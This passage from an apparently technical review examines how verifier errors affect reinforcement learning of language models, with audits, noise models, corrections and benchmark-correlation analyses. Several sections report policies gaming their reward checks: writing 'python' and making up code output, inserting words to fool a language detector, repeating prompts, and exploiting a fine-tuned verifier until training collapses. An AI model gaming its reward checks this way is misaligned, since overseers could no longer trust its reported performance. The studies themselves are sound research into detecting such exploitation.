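A second model may make the same mistakes as the verifier, so human judgment is a useful check. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) audited verdicts by hand in a setting without reference answers. They made false mathematical claims by removing one condition from a theorem, and trained a 4B model to disprove them. For example, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", with 2 as a counterexample. A separate program for each claim checks that the proposed counterexample meets the remaining conditions and contradicts the conclusion.

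Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these programs, so the researchers needed evidence that they worked. They started with a set of tests for the code but abandoned it because judging the code was slow and subjective. Many programs used shortcuts that were incomplete in theory but gave the right verdict on the cases that came up. The reward depends only on the verdicts, so the researchers audited the verdicts instead.

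They sampled 177 counterexamples for held-out claims, written by models from four training seeds and three training configurations. The programs had accepted 101 and rejected 76. One author, with graduate training in the subject, judged each counterexample independently.

| Program's verdict | Sampled | Author agreed | Author disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 101 | 99 | 2 |
| Rejected | 76 | 74 | 2 |
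| Total | 177 | 173 (97.7%) | 4 |

Reviewing the disagreements individually revealed the causes of two wrongful rejections. One happened because the model's instructions contained a small error about the required format. In the other, the claim was still true after the researchers removed a condition, so the model was right to give no counterexample. No test of the program's code would have found either problem.

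One of the two wrongly accepted counterexamples didn't contradict the conclusion, and the other contained a malformed mathematical object. Zouak and colleagues report that they traced none of the four errors to an incorrect program. That is hard to accept for the counterexample that didn't contradict the conclusion, because the program should also check that the conclusion fails.

The reported "false-accept rate" of 2.0% is the share of accepted responses that were wrong, not the share of wrong responses that the programs accepted. Converting one into the other requires the overall acceptance rate. If the programs accept half of all responses, the audit results imply that they reject about 2.6% of correct ones. If they accept only 10%, as might happen early in training, the same results would imply that they reject about 19%, because the same error rate would apply to many more rejections.

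The sample is also small. With two errors in 101 acceptances, the true share of wrong acceptances could be from about 0.5% to 7%. Zouak and colleagues found no sign that the policy was exploiting the programs, but if 1% of accepted responses exploited them, a sample of 101 would contain none of those responses about 36% of the time. They acknowledge that 177 verdicts from a single annotator give only a rough estimate. A single sample from trained models also cannot show whether the error rate was changing, but repeating the audit at several checkpoints would.

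## Which kinds of verifier error matter in training?

Random verifier errors mostly slow training down. Errors that a policy can learn to cause are more dangerous, because they can stop the policy from improving or destroy an ability it already had. A verifier's benchmark accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of error, and it can mislead even when every error is random.

### A model of random errors

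Suppose a policy answers a question correctly with probability *p*. The verifier accepts a share *c* of the correct responses and a share *f* of the wrong ones, and chance alone decides which responses it misjudges. Youden's index is then J = c − f, and the average reward is

m = pc + (1 − p)f = f + Jp

Every reward is either 0 or 1, so the rewards have a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). Correct responses earn *c* on average and wrong ones earn *f*. GRPO's advantages divide this difference by the standard deviation, so the gap becomes

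gap = J / √(m(1 − m))

Training favours correct responses more strongly when the gap is larger. The gap's sign depends only on J, but its size also depends on how often the policy is right.

### Two verifiers with the same J

Verifier A is strict and accepts 80% of correct responses and 2% of wrong ones. Verifier B is lenient and accepts 98% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones. Both have a J of 0.78, but their gaps differ.

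| Share of responses that are correct | Gap with A | Gap with B | Gap with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.62 | 1.74 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 1.59 | 1.59 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 1.74 | 2.62 | 3.33 |

When only 10% of responses are correct, 82% of the responses that A rewards are correct, compared with 35% for B. When 90% are correct, the rejections matter more, and 82% of the responses that B rejects are wrong, compared with 35% for A. A strict verifier like A therefore suits hard questions, and a lenient one like B suits questions that the policy has almost mastered.

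Accuracy does not show this because it depends on the share of correct responses in the benchmark. With 29.1% correct, as in VerifyBench-Hard, A would score 92.8% and B would score 85.2%. With 70.9% correct, the scores would swap.

The formula assumes large groups of responses. In groups of eight, with 10% of responses correct, the average gaps shrink to 1.82 for A and 1.55 for B. A's lead over B narrows because A rejects all eight responses in 44% of groups, compared with 7% for B, and the policy learns nothing from those groups.

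### Slower learning with the same end point

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same gap and used it to predict the course of training. In the notation above, their equation for a single question is

rate of change of p = η × gap × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except the gap is always positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. If J is positive, *p* rises towards 1. If J is negative, it falls towards 0, and if J is zero, it has no tendency to move either way. Noise changes how fast the policy learns, but not where it ends up as long as J stays positive.

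According to this equation, A and B take the same time to raise *p* from 10% to 90%. A is faster up to 50%, and B is faster after that. Beyond 90%, B is ahead, because false negatives slow training more when almost every response is correct. A group may then contain several correct responses scored zero, which makes the zero for a wrong one stand out less. With any fixed rate of false negatives, the share of wrong responses eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*s* after *s* steps, compared with 1/*s*² without them. Late in training, the policy trained with A would give about 2.9 times as many wrong responses as the one trained with B.

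Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen-2.5-3B with GRPO on Python problems and adding artificial errors to the rewards. Accuracy on separate validation problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, with the boundary near zero.

Few verifiers in the benchmarks have a negative J overall. One is Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which scored about 44% on VerifyBench (Yan) and has a J of about −0.12. But the equation applies to each question separately. If a reference answer is wrong, a verifier that follows it will reject correct responses and accept any wrong ones that match the reference. Its J is then negative on that question, even if its average J over the dataset is 0.9.

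The model also assumes that each error is independent of the response's content. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that drift during training, in which case the equation gives only the current direction. A policy that never answers a question correctly can't start learning it, because there is no correct answer to reward.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also studied random errors, using programming problems. The experiments flipped passes and failures with equal probability and drew new errors each time a problem came up again. Training lost little when up to 15% of verdicts were flipped, which corresponds to a J of 0.70. According to the paper, these controlled experiments don't model persistent blind spots.

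### Two corrections for noisy rewards

If developers know a verifier's error rates, they can try to correct for them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai and colleagues proposed two ways to do this under the same noise model.

The backward correction replaces each reward with an estimate of the true one:

corrected reward = (reward − f) / J

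For verifier B, an accepted response gets 1.03 and a rejected one gets −0.26. These values average to 1 over correct responses and 0 over wrong ones, the same averages a perfect verifier would give. The method needs both error rates, and dividing by J magnifies random variation when J is small.

The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, 1 − c. It gives accepted responses a weight of 1 − c and rejected ones a weight of −c. For verifier A, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Correct responses get an average weight of zero and wrong ones get −0.78, so training works by making wrong responses less likely.

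Neither correction has any effect if a developer feeds its output into standard GRPO. B's corrected rewards of 1.03 and −0.26 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues point this out in an appendix, and their implementation skips the division by the group's standard deviation.

It's hard to say why the corrections help, because under the noise model, errors shrink the average update by a factor of J but don't change its direction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in learning rate. Some of the benefit may come from calculating advantages differently. An uncorrected run that also skipped the group standardisation would help separate the two effects.

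When 10% of wrong responses were artificially marked correct and 20% of correct ones marked wrong, training with either correction worked nearly as well as training with clean rewards. In a test with real errors, TinyV rechecked responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected. These "appeals" also gave an estimate of the verifier's false-negative rate. Suppose the verifier accepts 600 responses and rejects 400, and TinyV overturns 15 of 40 sampled rejections. That suggests that 150 of the 400 rejections are false negatives, or 20% of the 750 correct responses. The estimate assumes that the verifier never accepts a wrong response and that TinyV's decisions are correct.

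The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests after training with each reward.

| Model | Before training | Rules | LLM judge | Rules with appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
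| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction gave the best average for all four models. Appeals on their own did worse than rules alone for three of them, possibly because TinyV added enough false positives to outweigh the false negatives it fixed. The LLM judge did worse than the rules for every model and left Llama less accurate than before training.

In another experiment, the verifier's error rate depended on the format of the response. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong responses, and it rejected 5% of correct ones in low-risk formats and 45% in high-risk formats, such as decimals. J was therefore 0.75 for low-risk formats and 0.35 for high-risk ones. Uncorrected training still lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

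This conflicts with the claim that noise affects only the speed of learning when J is positive. The corrected run learned from the same kind of noisy verdicts, so they contained enough information. The problem must therefore lie partly in how the uncorrected run turned verdicts into updates, although the results don't identify which part of that process is responsible.

### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

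Egashira and colleagues compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on the question and the response. If a verifier accepts every response that contains a certain word, the policy can learn to use that word, which raises the false-positive rate during training.

The researchers used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because they could check every answer exactly. They trained with DAPO and added one kind of error at a time to a perfect verifier. In most runs, the policy wrote four responses to each of 64 new questions per step, for 500 steps. The researchers then tested each trained model on 500 new sums.

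| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong responses | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct responses | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct responses in a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
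| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Before training* | 20.6% | 16.2% |

The random errors fit the noise model fairly well. Both kinds give a J of 0.5, and both models still learned most of the task, although OLMo was 13.5 points behind its clean run when trained with random false negatives. It might have caught up with more training.

Systematic false negatives did little harm, since the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English, which at first meant nearly all of them. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its responses. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but the verifier's error had changed how they wrote. The policy can't avoid the error if a verifier rejects every response to one type of question,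 so it can't learn anything from that type.

Systematic false positives were far worse. When the verifier accepted answers within a tolerance, its false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every response then earned the same reward, and learning stalled. The noise model can account for this plateau if J can change, because J falls to about zero when the verifier accepts everything.

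It can't explain the collapse with "python". That verifier still accepted every correct response, so J was 1 − f and could never become negative. By the equation for *p*, accuracy should have risen or stayed the same. Instead, the policy learned to write Python-like code and make up the code's output.

This is probably because the policy learns habits that apply to many questions, while the equation treats each question separately. If 20% of the policy's ordinary attempts are correct, working through the sum earns 0.2 on average, while writing "python" always earns 1. The policy starts its response before it has an answer, so training favours writing "python", even though a correct ordinary response would earn just as much. "Certainly" did less damage because the policy could write it and then do the arithmetic properly.

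### Predicting plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues defined a habit's conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the responses that show it, to measure how well the habit fits the task. If one of four responses is correct, the true advantages are +1.73 for that response and −0.58 for each of the others. A phrase that appears in the correct response and one wrong response has a conditional advantage of (1.73 − 0.58) / 2, or about 0.58.

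They then trained OLMo with many different three-word triggers. Four examples show the pattern.

| Trigger | Share of responses containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus. Triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common at the start of training, but tended to disappear if they were rare. The trigger "Reason step by" caused collapse because the policy learned to repeat the prompt, which contains those words, without answering.

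The same error can therefore harm one policy but not another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that trigger had no effect on it. But tolerances harmed this model more than the two base models. Training collapsed at every tolerance tested except 0.0001, the relative tolerance used in the cascade that Xin audited, and even that caused a plateau.

The clearest evidence against ranking verifiers by J comes from an experiment with one-sided tolerances. The researchers removed half of the accepted range, so the verifier accepted wrong answers only above the correct one, or only below it. It still accepted every correct response and accepted fewer wrong ones, so its initial J was higher. But training produced worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because the rewards taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

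The effect of an error also depends on how consistently the verifier makes it. When the verifier accepted wrong responses containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the word. Using a perfect verifier at one step in ten mostly eliminated the plateaus, but it was needed at one step in two to prevent the collapse.

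The researchers designed these simple errors for a single arithmetic task. The results were similar across three random seeds and with a 32B model, but real verifiers can have several overlapping faults that are harder to find.

### False positives in real code tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, examined errors that already existed in MBPP, a widely used dataset of short Python problems. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and some wrong programs pass them. MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per problem. A weak test accepts the same wrong program every time, so these false positives persist throughout training.

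Zhang trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the same 250 problems. One was rewarded for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extra ones. Each version had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang fixed the main comparison and its threshold in advance. The original, weaker tests would count as acceptable if the version trained with them scored less than 1.5 points below the other on 292 new problems.

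If we treat the extra tests as ground truth, the published figures imply that the original tests accept about 99% of correct programs and roughly a fifth of wrong ones, which is close to verifier B's rates.

The version trained on the extra tests finished only 0.20 points ahead on the new problems, and the upper bound on its lead was 0.75 points. Zhang graded both versions with the extra tests, which should have favoured the version trained on them, so the small difference is fairly convincing. But the models had improved by only about two points on average, and a lead of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The experiment therefore can't rule out that training without the extra tests makes the improvement meaningfully smaller.

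The weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. About 15% of the programs rewarded under them failed the extra tests. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed that 47.6% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The other failures had different explanations, such as extra tests that rejected correct code.

The problems that produced false positives were easy to identify before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. On problems that the check flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others.

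Their share didn't grow over the 400 steps. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, later ran both for 800 steps, and found no growth either time. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, however, the 800-step run would probably have missed a four-point rise. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output, so training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to look for weak tests.

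Training on the original tests may have hurt performance mainly on problems where those tests were weak. On new problems of this kind, the version trained on the extra tests led by 1.60 points, compared with 0.03 on the rest. But five problems accounted for 60% of the 1.60-point lead, and the effect was reversed in one of the other models.

### Why the false positives had different effects

Both experiments rewarded persistent false positives, but only one produced collapse. The main difference is probably whether the same exploit works on many questions. "Python" earned a reward on every sum, so each success reinforced the same behavior. A program that passes weak tests for one MBPP problem usually won't pass the tests for another. In the largest recurring group of false positives that Zhang examined, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

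The studies also differ in how much training changed the policy. Egashira and colleagues raised accuracy from about 20% to about 90% with clean rewards, while Zhang's models barely improved. A policy that changes so little is less likely to find an exploit. Zhang's conclusion is limited to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and short programming problems, so it doesn't contradict the collapse on arithmetic.

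The disagreement is over whether a positive J is enough. Zhang reads the lack of growth as support for Rad and colleagues' theory. But the theory also predicts that wrong responses will disappear, and their share fell in only one of the three models. The "python" result shows that the guarantee fails when one habit triggers errors across questions.

LLM judges can accept wrong responses because of their opening words. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong responses that began with a phrase like "Let's solve this problem step by step". A policy could use that opening on any question. The opening would be less reliable than the "python" trigger, which the policy stopped exploiting at 50% reliability, and it would do less harm if the policy still went on to solve the problem. Math-Verify rejects answers followed by a full stop, which is a safer error because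 a policy can avoid it by leaving out the full stop.

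## Do benchmark scores predict usefulness as a training reward?

Benchmark scores can probably separate bad verifiers from good ones, but there is little evidence that they can rank the good ones. Three research groups have both benchmarked verifiers and trained policies with them, but each group tested only a handful, and the main results appear to come from one training run per verifier. A much larger study of reference-free reward models found that scores predicted the models' usefulness well for one purpose but poorly for reinforcement learning.

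### Five verifiers on the same training questions

Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on DeepMath-103K, a large set of difficult mathematics questions, using a different verifier for each run. During training, the model generated 16 responses to each question. Every ten training steps, they tested it on three sets of mathematics problems (MATH500, AMC23 and Minerva Math), sampling eight answers to each problem and averaging the results.

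The table shows the five verifiers' scores on VerifyBench (Yan). The last column averages the published scores for numbers and expressions, the answer types that matter most in mathematics.

| Verifier | All answer types | Numbers and expressions |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| Math-Verify | 66.95% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 60.95% | 64.7% |

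The paper presents the training results only as curves of accuracy over time, smoothed in the main text and unsmoothed in an appendix. It reports no final scores, correlation coefficient or repeated runs. According to the text, the policies trained with the two highest-scoring verifiers, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, improved significantly, while weaker verifiers "may even degrade the model's capability". The text doesn't rank the training results of the other three verifiers.

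That is weaker evidence than it sounds. Five verifiers form ten pairs, so a benchmark with no predictive value would still have a 10% chance of ranking the best two highest. A developer could also guess without a benchmark that gpt-oss-20b is a better verifier than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A harder test would compare verifiers that score 92% and 95%.

The choice of training data also makes VerifyBench look more predictive. The training questions came from DeepMath-103K, which supplied about a sixth of the questions that Yan and colleagues used to build the benchmark, so the verifiers faced similar questions in both. The scores may not predict results as well for a developer who trains on chemistry questions.

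Training with a weak verifier may make the policy worse. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct has a Youden's index of 0.22 on VerifyBench, and the noise model in the previous section predicts slow improvement if its errors are random. If the policy really got worse with this verifier, then either the errors weren't random or the verifier did much worse on the policy's responses than on the benchmark, and the curves alone aren't enough to tell which.

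### Selecting training data with a verifier

Yan and colleagues also tried rejection sampling, in which a verifier filters a fixed collection of responses and another model learns to imitate the ones that remain. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 64 responses to each question in the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. Math-Verify, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each filtered the responses. For each verifier, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B for one pass over the accepted responses.

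After the same number of training steps, the copy trained on gpt-oss-20b's selection consistently beat the one trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's selection on GSM8K, MATH500 and SVAMP, a set of simple word problems. On VerifyBench, gpt-oss-20b had scored 94.8% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 73.05%. Of the ten possible pairs, this is the only one the paper compares in words.

Benchmark scores should predict a verifier's usefulness for rejection sampling better than for reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, the verifier judges each response once, and the model that wrote the responses isn't trained on the verdicts, so it can't drift towards responses that the verifier misjudges. Precision also matters more than recall, because a false positive puts a wrong solution into the training data, while a false negative only removes one of up to 64 usable examples.

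A poor verifier may still do little damage if most of the responses are correct. Suppose 90% are correct, and a verifier accepts 70% of the correct ones and 25% of the wrong ones. The accepted set is then 96% correct:

0.90 × 0.70 / (0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.25) = 0.96

### Six verifiers and a rank correlation of 0.6

Liu and colleagues report numbers that allow a closer check. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Open-S1, a set of challenging mathematics problems, separately with each of six verifiers. They sampled eight responses per question and made two passes through the data, using a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation. They then tested each policy on MATH500 and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, averaging over 32 attempts at each problem.

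| Verifier used in training | VerifierBench F1 | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (before training)* | – | 34.1% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Math-Verify | – | 63.1% | 8.9% | 7.2% |
| Tencent's verifier | 67.1% | 80.5% | 17.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.6% | 81.2% | 19.8% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.2% | 81.6% | 19.6% | 15.4% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 83.4% | 82.2% | 21.2% | 17.3% |
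| CompassVerifier-32B | 87.7% | 83.3% | 21.2% | 17.2% |

Math-Verify has no published score on VerifierBench, which leaves five verifiers to compare. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If *d* is the difference between a verifier's two ranks and *n* is the number of verifiers, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

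The two CompassVerifiers and Qwen3-14B each have the same rank on MATH500 as on VerifierBench. Tencent's verifier falls from third to fifth, and Qwen2.5-32B rises from fifth to third. The squared rank differences add up to 8, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. Using accuracy instead of F1 puts the five verifiers in the same order, so ρ doesn't change.

A correlation of 0.6 across five verifiers is weak evidence. Of the 120 ways to order five verifiers, 21 agree with the benchmark at least this well, so chance alone would produce such a result 17.5% of the time. The correlation also depends on the test. It is about 0.67 for AIME 2024 and 0.8 for AIME 2025, although AIME has so few questions that each is worth 3.3 percentage points.

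The positive correlation also depends on the two CompassVerifiers, which the benchmark's makers trained. Among the other three verifiers, a higher F1 goes with a worse training result on MATH500. Tencent's verifier has the highest F1 and the worst result, and Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest F1 and the best result.

VerifyBench (Yan) does no better here. Tencent's verifier scored 94.0% on that benchmark, ahead of both CompassVerifiers, but came behind both in training.

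### Why Qwen2.5-32B did better than its score

Qwen2.5-32B scores 25 F1 points lower than Tencent's verifier on VerifierBench, yet it gave better results on MATH500 and AIME 2024 when used as a training reward. Its VerifierBench score is lower partly because it helped select the benchmark's disputed responses. On VerifyBench-Hard, where a different panel chose the responses, Liu and colleagues measured a gap of only 10 points.

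Qwen2.5-32B may also have scored lower on VerifierBench because it had to give a verdict without reasoning first. If it could reason before judging during training, it was a better verifier there than on the benchmark.

A more general reason is that disputed responses are rare. CompassVerifier-32B is 27 points more accurate than Qwen2.5-32B on VerifierBench. If 5% of the responses in training were as hard to judge as those in the benchmark, and the two verifiers agreed on the rest, this gap would affect only about 1.4% of verdicts. The policies also had instructions to put their final answers in a box, which makes most responses easier to judge. It's therefore plausible that a 45-point difference in F1 leads to a difference of only 1.7 points on MATH500.

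The five MATH500 scores have a standard deviation of only 1.06 points, so their order may be partly luck. If repeated runs with the same verifier also varied by about a point, chance alone could produce nearly all of the spread. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much of the spread comes from the verifiers.

### What held back the policy trained with Math-Verify?

The policy trained with Math-Verify gained 29 points on MATH500, while the others gained between 46 and 49. No other difference in this experiment was large. Liu and colleagues take this gap as a sign that rule-matching tools have become inadequate as training data grows more varied, but it could have several other causes.

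The training data put rule-based checking at a disadvantage. To make the test harder, the researchers removed from Open-S1 every problem with an integer answer. Integers are the easiest answers for a program to check, and a larger share of the remaining answers would have been fractions, formulas and other awkward forms.

However, data alone probably can't explain a deficit of 17 to 20 points. Even on questions that rules often misjudge, adding TinyV raised accuracy on MATH by only one point. Rules can also train a base model to a good level on MATH500, at least with suitable data. Huang and colleagues trained another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, with Math-Verify alone and raised its MATH500 score from 64.6% to 80.0%. Adding a model to check the rejected responses raised the score to 82.4%.

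Answer extraction is a more likely cause. A base model doesn't yet follow instructions reliably, so it may omit the box around its answer or keep writing after it has answered. Math-Verify could then easily extract the wrong text, while a language model that reads the whole response can often identify the intended answer. Suppose 30% of the policy's responses are correct and the verifier accepts no wrong ones. If it accepts 95% of the correct responses, it would reject all eight responses in 7% of groups. If extraction failures lowered that to 30%, it would reject all eight in 47% of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups.

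A wrong setting could have the same effect. In Xin's audit, one configuration of Math-Verify rejected most of the boxed answers that another accepted. Liu and colleagues name the tool but don't give the version or settings they used for the training run.

Math-Verify graded all six policies on the final test, which makes the result more puzzling. The policy trained on Math-Verify's rewards should have learned to write answers that Math-Verify can parse. If anything, the grading favoured this policy, yet it came last. This suggests that the policy received too few rewards to learn properly, and that mismatched answer formats on the final test don't fully explain its low score.

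The researchers could run three simple checks: publish the share of groups in which every response was rejected, have people judge a sample of those rejections, and grade the finished policies with a different tool. Until someone runs them, Math-Verify's result shouldn't count as evidence that benchmark scores predict training results. Adding it to the correlation would also be misleading. If Math-Verify came last on VerifierBench too, ρ would rise from 0.6 to 0.77, even though the benchmark would be no better at ranking the other five.

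### A better verifier that trained a worse policy

Huang and colleagues found a case in which improving a verifier's score made the training result worse. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, the same model fine-tuned on verification. Each served as the second stage of their hybrid verifier, after Math-Verify.

They first measured both versions on responses that Math-Verify hadn't accepted. Fine-tuning raised average precision across four datasets from 0.68 to 0.73 and average recall from 0.49 to 0.62. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B with each hybrid on DeepScaleR, a set of math questions taken mostly from competitions. The table shows the verifiers' precision and recall on DeepScaleR itself, and the policy's results at each run's best checkpoint.

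| Model added to Math-Verify | Precision | Recall | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.3% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 20.4% | 57.3% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.69 | 0.58 | 17.8% | 55.6% |

Youden's index (J) also favours the fine-tuned version. Random guessing has a precision of 0.07 on these items, so about 7% of the responses are correct. At that rate, the original model accepts 1.6% of the wrong responses and the fine-tuned one 2.0%, which gives J values of about 0.48 and 0.56. Fine-tuning made the verifier better or left it about the same by almost any static measure, but the policy's average was 1.7 points lower with the fine-tuned version.

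Comparing best checkpoints understates the difference. After about 450 training iterations, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply, but the same policy did worse when GPT-4o judged its answers. Training eventually collapsed, and the researchers concluded that the policy was exploiting the verifier. The reward and GPT-4o's judgments did not diverge this way in the run with the original model. On Skywork-OR1, another mathematics dataset, performance fell from 58.7% to 55.5% with the fine-tuned verifier.

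The static test couldn't have revealed this because its responses came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a finished model that had never received rewards from either verifier.

A higher score didn't always lead to a worse result. xVerify-3B-Ia had better precision (0.84) and recall (0.65) on the DeepScaleR items than either version of the 1.5B model. When Huang and colleagues used it in training, the average reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of the average based on GPT-4o's verdicts. Training didn't collapse, and the policy reached 21.7% on AIME 2024 in the final steps.

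Huang and colleagues also tested the verifiers on responses designed to fool them. Averaged over the six types of attack in the main results, the success rate was 18% against the original 1.5B model, 22% against the fine-tuned one and 0.4% against xVerify-3B-Ia. This test would have identified xVerify as the safe choice, but the other two rates are too similar to have predicted that only the fine-tuned model would fail. The researchers suggest that their policy may have been too weak to find the original model's faults, in which case a stronger policy might exploit both.

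### Selection and training with RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues studied the same question for 113 reference-free reward models, a much larger sample. They used best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N responses to a question and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, wrote 16 responses to each question from seven tests covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and other skills, and each reward model chose among them.

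The average score on RewardBench 2 had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average result across the seven tests. (Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, not just their order. For the five verifiers above, it is about 0.6, the same as the rank correlation.) The factuality domain predicted results best overall, and the mathematics domain was especially useful for predicting results in mathematics and coding. The focus and ties domains were less useful because none of the tests directly measures the skills they cover.

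If the 113 models were independent, the margin of error would put the true correlation between about 0.82 and 0.91. But the researchers trained many of these reward models themselves, and models that share a base model and training data aren't independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. This is still much stronger evidence than anything available for answer verifiers.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, RewardBench 2 scores could roughly identify weak reward models but couldn't rank the decent ones. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. An existing version, trained directly on preference data without a reward model, had averaged 60.3. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores tended to produce worse results, but those scoring anywhere from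 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the model to about the same level as the existing version.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores did badly as training rewards. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, for example when a reward model based on Llama Instruct trained a policy based on Tulu. It also dropped when the reward model was trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy. The drop from mismatched starting models persisted when the penalty that keeps the policy close to its original version was made stronger or weaker. Other benchmarks also predicted best-of-N results well and reinforcement learning results poorly. The first version of *RewardBench* may have been even less reliable, since *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that *RewardBench* scores were negatively correlated with training results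 among the top models.

### Why selection is easier to predict

Best-of-N is almost the same task as the benchmark. In both, the reward model has to give the highest score to the best response in a fixed set, and its scores don't affect later responses. In reinforcement learning, the scores change the policy, so the reward model soon has to score responses unlike those in the benchmark. A reward model is probably more reliable on responses that resemble its own base model's output, which may be why it matters so much whether the policy and the reward model start from the same model.

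Training also depends on how far apart a reward model's scores are, while best-of-N selection depends only on which response scores highest. Suppose one reward model gives good responses 2 points and bad ones 0, and another gives them 0.2 and 0. Best-of-N selects the same responses with either model. In PPO, a penalty for moving away from the original policy is subtracted from the reward. If learning to write good responses adds a penalty of 0.5, the policy gains 1.5 overall with the first reward model but loses 0.3 with the second, so training favors good responses only with the first. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that training depends on the variance of a reward model's scores as well as on its accuracy.

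Answer verifiers avoid this problem because they usually give a reward of 0 or 1. They may also depend less on sharing a base model with the policy, since they can compare the response with a reference answer. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was a good verifier for a Qwen policy. But the policy and all five language models that Liu and colleagues used as verifiers were Qwen models or built on them, so the verifiers' ranking might change with a policy from another family.

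### Easy and hard answers

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* is the closest thing to a 2026 replication. It tests Math-Verify and 13 model-based verifiers on Principia VerifyBench, a new set of 168 items. It also compares policies trained with a rule-based verifier and with a model-based one. This comparison tests the broad choice between rules and models, but it can't show whether the benchmark ranks the 13 models correctly.

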